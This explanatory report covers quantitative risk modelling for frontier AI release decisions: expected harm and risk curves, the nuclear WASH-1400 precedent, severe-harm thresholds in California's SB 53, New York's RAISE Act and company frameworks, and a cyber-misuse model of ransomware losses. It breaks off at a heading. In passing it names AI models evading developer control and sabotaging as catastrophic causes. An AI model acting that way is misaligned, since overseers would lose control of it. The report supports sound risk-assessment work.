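# Quantitative risk models for approving frontier AI releases, and how they represent severe harm

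## What a risk model adds to a release decision

A risk model is an explicit account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm, with estimates of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Developers and regulators build these accounts to help decide whether to release frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time), to whom, and with what safeguards. Risk modelling for AI is still young and borrows heavily from nuclear and aviation safety. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to carry out "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the phrase. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that specialists have reached no consensus on what it should mean.

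A risk model helps estimate how much serious harm releasing an AI model would add. Deciding whether that amount is acceptable also requires a limit, which somebody has to choose.

### The basic terms in one example

In an invented example, a developer is about to release a frontier model that is good at breaking into computer networks. Criminal groups already lock hospital computers for ransom, and some patients get treatment too late while the computers are down. The model's skill at intrusion is a hazard, which means a source of possible harm, and the injury to patients is the harm. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, measured here by the number of patients seriously injured.

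Suppose 20 groups attack hospitals, each makes 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and a successful attack injures three patients on average. Multiplying these numbers gives an expected harm of 30 injured patients a year, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is also the baseline risk, because it would exist without the new model. Now suppose releasing the model leads five more groups to attack and raises the success rate to 6%. The expected harm becomes 25 × 10 × 0.06 × 3, or 45 injured patients a year. The release adds 15 injured patients a year, which is the marginal risk.

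Uplift is the AI model's effect on each factor. Here, the model increases the number of attackers by a quarter and raises their success rate by one percentage point. It could also have raised the number of attempts per group or the damage per attack. Because the factors multiply, these two modest uplifts increase the harm by half.

The same sum accounts for safeguards. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, which most later work takes its definitions from, illustrate their effect with an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. In the hospital case, suppose that account checks keep out the five newcomers but not the 20 practised groups. The added harm then falls from 15 patients to 6, although the AI model and its abilities are unchanged. An AI model therefore has a separate risk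 figure for each way of releasing it.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick, both engineering consultants, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer forms a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

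The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk more briefly, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A combination need not be a product, and Kaplan and Garrick objected specifically to the product, because multiplying probability by consequence can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent nuisance.

In the hospital example, the 15 extra patients could be an average over three very different scenarios that cannot occur in the same year, and the multiplication would hide those differences.

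| Scenario | Added probability per year | Patients injured | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burst of attacks on single hospitals | 10% | 50 | 11.1% |
| An attack on a regional hospital network | 1% | 500 | 1.1% |
| An attack on a software supplier that hundreds of hospitals share | 0.1% | 5,000 | 0.1% |

Each row contributes five patients to the average of 15 extra injuries a year, but no single year has 15. Almost nine years in ten have none, and one year in a thousand has 5,000. A health service that could cope with the top row might be overwhelmed by the bottom one. Plotting the last column against the number of patients gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. They define risk as the whole curve, and expected harm is only its mean.

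Their scheme can be extended in two ways. The consequence can have several parts, such as deaths and financial loss, each with its own scale. The list can also include a row for everything nobody has thought of, with its own probability. They proposed this row in response to critics of reactor safety analysis, who had complained that any finite list of accidents is incomplete.

### Chance variation and ignorance

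A figure such as 45 patients a year is uncertain for two reasons. The first is chance. If each of 250 independent attempts a year had a 6% chance of success, an average of 15 would succeed, but the count in most years would fall between about 8 and 22. The second is that nobody knows the true success rate. If specialists' estimates run from 6% to 10%, the long-run average lies somewhere between 15 and 25 successful attacks a year. More research can narrow the range of estimates, but it can't reduce the variation due to chance.

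Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability. They defined frequency as the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and probability as a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. To give probabilities a fixed meaning, they imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A person who assigns probability 0.632 to an event is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. This definition lets an analyst assign probabilities to events that happen only once, such as the release of a particular AI model. It also makes a single risk curve insufficient, because each possible value of the success rate yields its own curve. The analyst should instead report a family of curves, with a degree of belief in each.

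The second kind of uncertainty, often called epistemic, is large for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the short historical record, outside researchers' limited access, and the way developers make these systems, by fitting billions of internal values to data instead of designing parts with known functions. A single figure without a range therefore leaves out most of what a decision-maker would want to know about its quality.

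### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Developers have mostly relied on capability tests instead. They compare what a model can do with a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. In the example, the threshold might be the ability to break into a simulated hospital network without human help. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that the decision-maker will accept, such as no more than 20 additional injured patients a year.

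*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, and collects examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. When the paper was written, in mid-2024, three AI companies had published capability thresholds, but none appeared to have a clear risk threshold. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds", but it defined those limits by model capability.

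The intrusion test measures at most one of the four factors that determine how many people could be hurt, the success rate, and only if real hospitals resemble the simulated one. If hospitals have good backups, so that an attack injures 0.3 patients on average instead of three, releasing a model that passes the test adds 1.5 injured patients a year. If the backups are poor and the model draws in 80 new groups instead of five, it adds 150. The same test score can therefore accompany a hundredfold difference in harm. Koessler and colleagues describe the missing factors in general terms as the number of malicious actors, their ability and willingness to use the model, and how well society has prepared. In Touzet and colleagues' modelling terms, a capability score is an input to a risk model, never its output.

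Capability thresholds can err in either direction. A dangerous-looking capability may lead to little harm because few people want to misuse it or defences are strong, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold set without regard to likelihood can be needlessly strict. Thresholds for hacking and for biology, each set by a separate judgement about capabilities, may also tolerate very different amounts of harm without anybody noticing. Estimating the harm from each in a common unit would reveal the difference.

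Capability, however, is much easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues (2024) accept this, and they recommended that companies keep relying mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set them. Describing the risk in words takes less work than estimating it, but this has a weakness familiar from other fields. Paté-Cornell (2025) observes that it typically yields adjectives, such as a "small" risk or one "bigger" than another. Two people can agree that a risk is small while one has in mind ten injured patients and the other a thousand.

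### The nuclear precedent

Advocates of AI risk modelling often cite the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the first large attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex machine from the failure of its parts. The study's history partly supports their case but should also worry them.

The study grew out of an awkward position for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its 1957 report on the worst possible reactor accident had described alarming consequences without giving a credible probability for them. In a 1965 update, the consequences looked even worse because reactors had grown. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the present regulator, the commission hired a contractor to estimate the probabilities and got figures between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. It recognised these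 as impossibly optimistic and did not publish the update. In 1972 it tried again on a larger scale, under Norman Rasmussen of MIT and the commission's own Saul Levine. Rasmussen warned at the outset that the results might be badly inaccurate because there was too little data.

His team relied on two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with logical ANDs and ORs. For example, a hospital loses its patient records if an intruder gets in AND the backups fail, and the intruder gets in through a deceptive email OR unpatched software. An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or a stolen password, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Analysts put a probability on every branch and multiply along each path.

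Multiplying probabilities this way can greatly understate the risk when failures share a cause. Two pumps that each fail one time in a thousand will fail together one time in a million if their failures are independent. But if the same crew has maintained both pumps incorrectly, the true figure may be close to one in a thousand.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over as regulator, published the final report in October 1975 and presented it with great confidence. Its press release said that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance each year of being killed in a reactor accident. Critics attacked the calculations and the tone. After pressure from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

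Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the fault trees and event trees sound and wanted them used more widely, though one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could establish with high confidence that core melts were as rare as claimed. They could not determine whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, partly because of thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common causes, but they could not say by how much. They also considered the study's executive summary, by far its most widely read part, a poor description of the full report.

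The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979, in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It also supported the "extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking". Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, with due regard to the criticisms, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. Later accounts sometimes call the statement a rejection of the study, which is too strong. A staff survey of December 1978, which the NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) circulated in a licensing case, found that many documents mentioned the study but that it had played a substantive part in only a few.

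Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and let coolant escape slowly, and operators misled by their instruments shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Regulators had long concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error were important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, the Lewis group had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The accident revived the method, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing it as important to licensing reviews and research priorities.

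By Bartel's account, Three Mile Island only partly vindicated the Reactor Safety Study. The study was right about which class of accident deserved attention, and right that the containment would hold in severe core damage. But it had not identified the sequence that occurred, in which operators misread the plant's condition and turned off the pumps, and the pressurised-water reactor it had analysed had a different design and manufacturer. A single accident cannot confirm a yearly probability, and this one did not restore the credibility of the figure that the NRC had just disowned. An article from the American Nuclear Society, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, adds that the method's eventual success has given histories of it a "narrative of inevitability" that hides decades of failed attempts.

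The analogy with AI is even weaker than the nuclear history alone suggests. Jackson and colleagues note that nuclear analysts can specify most failures in advance, while a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that are hard to see. Misuse also adds an opponent, such as a ransomware group, that looks for another way to make the system fail once engineers have fixed the first.

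The NRC's 1979 distinction between comparing options and trusting an absolute figure also applies to AI releases. In the hospital example, an open release adds 15 injured patients a year and a release with account checks adds 6. Suppose the modeller has misjudged the damage, and each attack injures six patients instead of three. The two figures become 30 and 12. The checks still remove three-fifths of the added harm, so the comparison between the two releases still holds. But if the limit is 20 extra patients a year, the open release is now above it instead of below it.

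## Which outcomes count as severe harm

A limit of 20 extra injured patients a year works only if everyone agrees to count injured patients. There is no such agreement for frontier models. California and New York set the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, OpenAI sets it at thousands, and Anthropic gives no number. Anyone building a risk model has to pick one threshold or report against several, because the threshold determines which scenarios affect the final figure.

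### The line in state law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, has the most exact definition. The act's text, archived in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The act gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so it specifies the severity but not the likelihood needed for a risk threshold.

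Serious injuries count the same as deaths toward the law's limit, but summaries of the law tend to omit them. A California Assembly analysis of the bill shortens the limit to "50 deaths" in its summary, although its list of definitions includes serious injuries. A chemical release that killed five people and seriously injured 60 would exceed the limit in the statute but fall far short of 50 deaths.

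The model must also have done one of the following: given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The oversight condition excludes many cases. A ransomware gang that directs a model through each step of an intrusion is providing oversight, so on a plain reading the hospital attacks in the earlier example fall outside the definition, regardless of how many patients they hurt.

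Developers also need not count information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). This is roughly a legal version of marginal risk, measured against a baseline without foundation models, so a developer can't excuse an answer by showing that a rival's model would have given it too. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss.

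New York has adopted the same definition almost word for word, including California's limits, causes and exclusions. Governor Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended wording, published in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

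Both laws set a much lower threshold for some reports to the authorities. A "critical safety incident" occurs if a developer loses control of a frontier model and even one person is hurt, or if theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leads to an injury.

### The lines companies draw for themselves

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide which capabilities call for safeguards. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 draft, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same economic threshold but gave the number of people only as "many individuals". OpenAI says the high threshold is meant to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also cover many smaller harms.

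Severity is one of five tests that OpenAI uses in its risk framework to decide whether a capability is relevant. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to place the Astra model at the highest level for cyber capability.

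In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address the requirements of Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as remaining the foundation of its approach, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore exceed this threshold but would not count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to classify its models.

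Anthropic also keeps the legal definition separate from its own, but its own has no figures. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves SB 53's thresholds to separate compliance documents. The closest it comes to a number is its criterion for new chemical and biological weapons, which count if they could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. By official counts, that pandemic killed about seven million people, roughly 140,000 times the 50 people in California's SB 53 threshold.

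Anthropic's policy also counts an increase in the probability of a later harm. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". To represent this outcome, a risk model has to include the later catastrophe and estimate how much more likely the sabotage has made it.

Among the other large developers, xAI has come closest to the statutory form. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to "severe harm" without quantifying it, and defines capability levels at which a model could contribute to it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 described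 in words catastrophic scenarios such as the spread of high-impact biological weapons. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

| Document | People | Money | Single incident required? | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | Yes | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model; evading control |
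| RAISE Act, New York State Senate, from January 2027 | Same | Same | Yes | Same |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not in the definition | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | No number; COVID-19 as yardstick for new weapons | No number | No | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research |
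| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No number | No number | No | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI |
| Meta, February 2025 | No number; described scenarios | No number | No | Cyber; chemical and biological |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | No explicit condition | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |

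### Deaths paired with dollars

Dividing the dollar limit in a definition by the number of people gives a rough comparison of the two limits. In the state laws, $1 billion divided by 50 people is $20 million per casualty. xAI's limits come to $10 million per death. OpenAI's wording is too loose to give a single figure. Reading it as 2,000 people and $200 billion gives $100 million per casualty, but other readings of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" give figures from about $22 million to $450 million. One survey of forecasters defined a catastrophe as one million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which gives the lowest figure, $100,000 per death, or 1/200 of the figure in the state laws.

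The limits are alternative triggers, and passing either one is enough, so none of these ratios is a price on a life. Under SB 53, an incident with 40 serious injuries and $900 million of lost property does not qualify, because it passes neither limit. It would qualify if California valued each casualty at $20 million, since the harm would then total $1.7 billion. The bill's history also suggests this. An earlier draft, described in another California Assembly analysis, set the limit at 100 people with the same $1 billion. The change to 50 doubled the ratio from $10 million to $20 million, but legislators probably had not decided to value a casualty twice as highly.

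The ratios show which limit a disaster will usually reach first. Under the survey's definition it is the money limit, since a disaster that kills a million people will usually have done $100 billion of damage long before the millionth death. A financial disaster with no deaths would also count, so a forecaster who pictures a million dead is answering a much narrower question than the survey's. The limit on people matters more in the state laws, because a weapon can easily kill or injure 51 people in one place while doing a few million dollars of damage.

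The definitions can't be ranked from lenient to strict. An attack that kills 5,000 people and does $20 billion of damage is a severe harm under OpenAI's definition but not a catastrophe in the survey, while a cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody is a catastrophe in the survey but falls below OpenAI's threshold. If one team reports a 1% chance of "catastrophe" under the survey's definition and another reports a 2% chance of severe harm under OpenAI's, readers can't tell which team expects more harm.

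In a single risk model, the probability of severe harm depends on the threshold used to define it. In the hospital table of the previous section, the chance of more than 50 injured patients is 1.1% a year, and the chance of thousands is 0.1%. The most likely scenario in that table, with exactly 50 injured, falls one patient short of the state threshold. It would also fail to qualify because it is a burst of separate attacks and because a gang directs them. An official who hears only that the yearly risk of severe harm is 0.1% cannot know that a different, equally official definition would make it eleven times higher.

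### Three cases at the edge

#### Many small attacks

Suppose a release leads to 1,000 additional ransomware attacks in a year, each of which seriously injures three patients and destroys $2 million worth of data. Together, the attacks injure 3,000 people and destroy $2 billion worth of data, far above both limits in SB 53. But each attack reaches only 6% of the limit on people and 0.2% of the limit on property, so none of them counts if each is a separate incident.

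Neither state law defines the word "incident" by itself, so it is not entirely clear whether each attack counts as a separate incident. A prosecutor could argue that one program spreading by itself through 1,000 hospitals is a single incident. The argument would be weaker for 1,000 attacks by unconnected gangs that used the same model. OpenAI's definition doesn't require a single incident, and 3,000 gravely injured people would satisfy its wording. The attacks might still fail OpenAI's requirement that the harm be immediate or irreversible, because the injuries build up over a year in which defenders could respond.

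Expected harm adds up incidents of every size, and in this case nearly all of the sum would come from incidents below the statutory limit. A yearly figure for expected harm therefore cannot be compared directly with that limit. The analyst has to calculate separately the probability of at least one incident above it.

#### A long hospital outage

Suppose one attack disables a group of hospitals for two months, during which they treat 100,000 patients. Normally 2% of these patients, or 2,000 people, would die. Because the outage delays some treatment, the rate rises to 2.08%, and 80 more people die. Doctors can trace perhaps two of the deaths to a particular failure, such as a missing allergy record.

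If all 80 deaths count, the outage passes the state limit. They could count, since the developer's work need only "materially contribute" to them. Proving that it did would be harder. Even without an attack, the number of deaths among 100,000 such patients would typically vary by about 45 in either direction by chance. An increase of 80 is less than twice that, so a good lawyer would argue that chance could explain it. In New York the developer has a further defence, because New York State Senate's *S. 8828* preserves its right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible. The developer could blame the hospitals' lack of backups, for example.

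The money limit would capture only some of the losses. Destroyed records are intangible property and should count. It is doubtful whether lost income and the cost of moving patients are "damage to, or loss of, property", and the definition expressly excludes the fall in the hospital company's share value. OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" would cover more of these costs, but OpenAI's limit is at least 200 times higher. Under the definitions in use, an event with 80 deaths is therefore either unproven or too small to count as severe harm, and much of its effect is indirect harm that the limits were not designed to measure.

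#### A lasting loss of political control

A government could use a frontier model to watch its opponents and flood the press with forged material, and stay in power after losing an election, without killing anyone or destroying any property. SB 53 has no measure for this kind of harm. The scheme also does not fit the causes listed in the act, because the people running it are supervising the model. If the federal government did this lawfully, the act would exclude the activity altogether.

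Such a case seems to fit OpenAI's test of irreversibility, but a capability has to meet all five tests, and this case lacks the casualties that another test requires. OpenAI's April 2025 revision also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for leaving out persuasion, the rule that harms must be "instantaneous or irremediable", which he traces to Meta. He grants that the rule has some merit, since people can deal with some harms after they begin, but he objects that a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become problems.

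Anthropic's wording better fits the loss of self-government. It covers the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the policy's threshold for automated research mentions rapid disruptions to the global balance of power. A stolen election in a large country might qualify on either ground, but one in a small country probably would not. Google DeepMind instead defines a capability level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Neither company has said how much loss of self-government would count as severe harm.

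### The case for counting, and its price

A legislature has good reasons to accept these gaps. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations. Courts need a definition of catastrophic risk to impose such penalties, and employees need one to judge whether the act would protect them if they reported a risk. "More than 50 people" gives both a specific threshold. The single-incident condition and the list of causes make harm easier to attribute, because they tie it to one event and to something the model did. Without them, a developer might have to account for every crime in which somebody had used its product.

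Countable definitions also make estimates testable. If two teams forecast the probability of an incident with more than 50 casualties, later events can show which forecast was closer. Nobody can score a forecast of "fundamental destabilization" without first agreeing on what would count, and that agreement is hardest to reach after the event. Anthropic acknowledges a related difficulty in its policy, which gives developers flexibility in how they evaluate risk thresholds and argue for safety. It concedes that developers may have very different views of what makes a good assessment.

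The argument for wider definitions is that people tend to manage the harms they have to count. If a company must assess single incidents with 50 casualties, it has little legal reason to model a thousand smaller ones, although they may do more harm in total. This gap may also persist, because SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "catastrophic risk". New York's new oversight office, however, may recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its yearly report.

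The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of document. A statute needs a threshold that a court can apply, and the narrow definitions suit that purpose reasonably well. A risk model doesn't need to stop at that threshold. It can estimate the whole range of casualties and losses, add up the small incidents separately, and then calculate the probability of exceeding the limits set by California, OpenAI or anyone else. Loss of political control needs its own scale. Leaving it out because the law has no number for it in effect counts that harm as zero. Kaplan and Garrick's scheme permits a separate scale, since a consequence can have several parts. A scale of written descriptions would do for a start, running for example from one disputed local election to a national government that voters can no longer remove.

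## How a cyberattack risk model is built, and what one found

Cybercrime is a convenient subject for a first full risk model because its losses are mostly financial, attacks are frequent enough to leave records, and criminals already use AI. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has developed a method for estimating the yearly loss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in general terms, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

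The method has six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, split each one into factors, and estimate those factors for a world without useful AI. They then pick test scores that indicate how capable an AI model is, and ask experts how a model with a given score would change each factor. Finally, a computer combines the answers into a range of yearly losses.

### Four numbers to multiply

Every scenario uses the same formula:

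$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times \text{probability of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

An actor can be one person or a criminal group. The hospital example at the start of the report had the same form, with injured patients instead of dollars.

In another invented example, 50 groups each make four attempts a year to attack companies. If 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million, the ten successful attacks cost $20 million a year. With help from AI, 75 groups each make six attempts a year, 8% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2.5 million. The 36 successful attacks then cost $90 million a year, $70 million more than without AI.

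| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 75 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Attempts per group | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Damage per success | $2m | $2.5m | 1.25 | 15% |
| Yearly loss | $20m | $90m | 4.5 | 100% |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but together the increases multiply the loss by 4.5. Each factor's contribution in dollars depends on the order in which the factors change. The higher success rate adds $12 million if it comes first and almost $34 million if it comes last. Murray and colleagues therefore use Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. They apply it to logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount in any order. The success rate's share is then log 1.6 divided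 by log 4.5, or 31%.

### Choosing the attacks

No team can model every possible cyberattack, so SaferAI's modellers sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, then looked for combinations worth modelling. Their scale for attackers, taken from the research organisation RAND, has five levels, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, dropped unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list.

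| Attacker | Target | Type of attack | Estimated yearly loss with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur individual | Smaller firms and regional banks | Invoice fraud | Higher; the largest relative increase |
| One to three criminals | Data-rich organisations | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium firms | Theft and sale of passwords | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Banks, shops, telecoms firms | Overloading online services | Higher |
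| Criminal group of about ten | Small and medium firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state-backed group | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state-backed group | Large electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Defence contractor | Espionage | Lower |

The estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but the modellers had left out attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference, which weakens the result as evidence about cyberattacks in general. They also favoured common attacks and so left out entirely new ones, an omission that matters most for rare, extreme losses.

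The two ransomware scenarios, like the two sabotage scenarios, are paired to test whether AI lets attackers move from small victims to large, better-defended ones. The evidence is mixed. For ransomware, the model showed more groups attacking small firms but little change in the number attacking large ones. For sabotage of electricity companies, the number of attackers grew more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones.

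### A baseline of $102 million

Murray and colleagues publish the full working for one scenario, ransomware against firms with roughly 75 to 250 employees. Their baseline is:

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{m} \approx \$102\text{m}$$

The modellers estimated the number of actors, ten, from a chain of assumptions. They started with about 700 individuals and groups that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. This total assumes that the three largest suppliers have 150 such partners each, based on one large supplier known to have had 193, and that five smaller suppliers have 50 each. The modellers took about 200 of the 700 to be organised groups of ten people. They assumed that 40% of these groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those use the scenario's form of extortion, and that 29% of the groups still remaining break in the way the scenario describes.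 This leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. Lower and higher percentages gave a range of one to 40 groups.

The modellers made three rough estimates of how many attacks a group of ten attempts each year. They estimated about 150 from the group's available working time, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income the group would need to keep going. They chose 200, giving most weight to working time. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model uses 6.4%. With that rate, the records of successful attacks would imply about 550 attempts, which is above the top of the modellers' range, 500. Neither 200 nor 550 is obviously right, but using 550 would make the baseline, which excludes the effect of AI, almost three times as high.

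The probability of success comes from splitting the attack into stages. The modellers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 broad objectives, and kept those that this attack could not do without. They treated two as certain to succeed and estimated nine:

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 \times 0.85 \times 0.65 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 \approx 0.064$$

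Each number is the probability that an attacker who has passed the previous stage will pass this one. Every probability is at least 50%, but only about one attack in 16 gets through all nine stages. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, a modest improvement at every stage can have a large effect. If AI raised each probability by a tenth of its value, the chance of overall success would rise from 6.4% to 15%.

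The damage per successful attack is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, which assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The total excludes harm with no dollar value assigned, such as injury or distress.

An outside expert reviewed each baseline, and the modellers usually accepted the corrections. They acknowledge that a reviewer who starts from someone else's finished numbers may stay too close to them. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them, which would cost more.

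### From a test score to a criminal's success rate

To estimate the effect of AI, the modellers needed risk indicators, which are measurable signs of an AI model's capability. They examined 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has about 40 exercises from hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Both had reliable scoring, and the AI models of the time were far from solving all the tasks in either.

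Each factor depends on one of the two benchmarks, and some of the links are weak. The modellers tied the number of criminal groups to BountyBench and the size of the ransom to Cybench, but they concede that the ransom's size probably has little to do with either. A company bases what it pays on its finances, backups and insurance, and a score on hacking exercises is a poor guide to those.

The modellers also had to make benchmark scores concrete for experts, so they ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked what would happen if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task and every easier one. They ranked Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has no such measure, so an AI model ranked its tasks and a cybersecurity expert checked part of the list.

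Real AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the modellers knew of came from OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which solved the tasks they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The modellers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would take the sum past 113. Codex had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect, and it means that the experts were judging an imaginary AI model with a different pattern of strengths from the real one.

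For Cybench, the study used the result from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. This result and the BountyBench one make up what the study calls the "state of the art". Newer AI models have long superseded both systems, and the BountyBench figure was probably too low even at the time, because nobody had added newer models to its leaderboard. The study also has a "saturated" setting, for an AI model that can solve the hardest tasks the experts considered. This setting is probably the better guide to current models, but the risk model cannot represent any improvement beyond it.

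### Asking the experts

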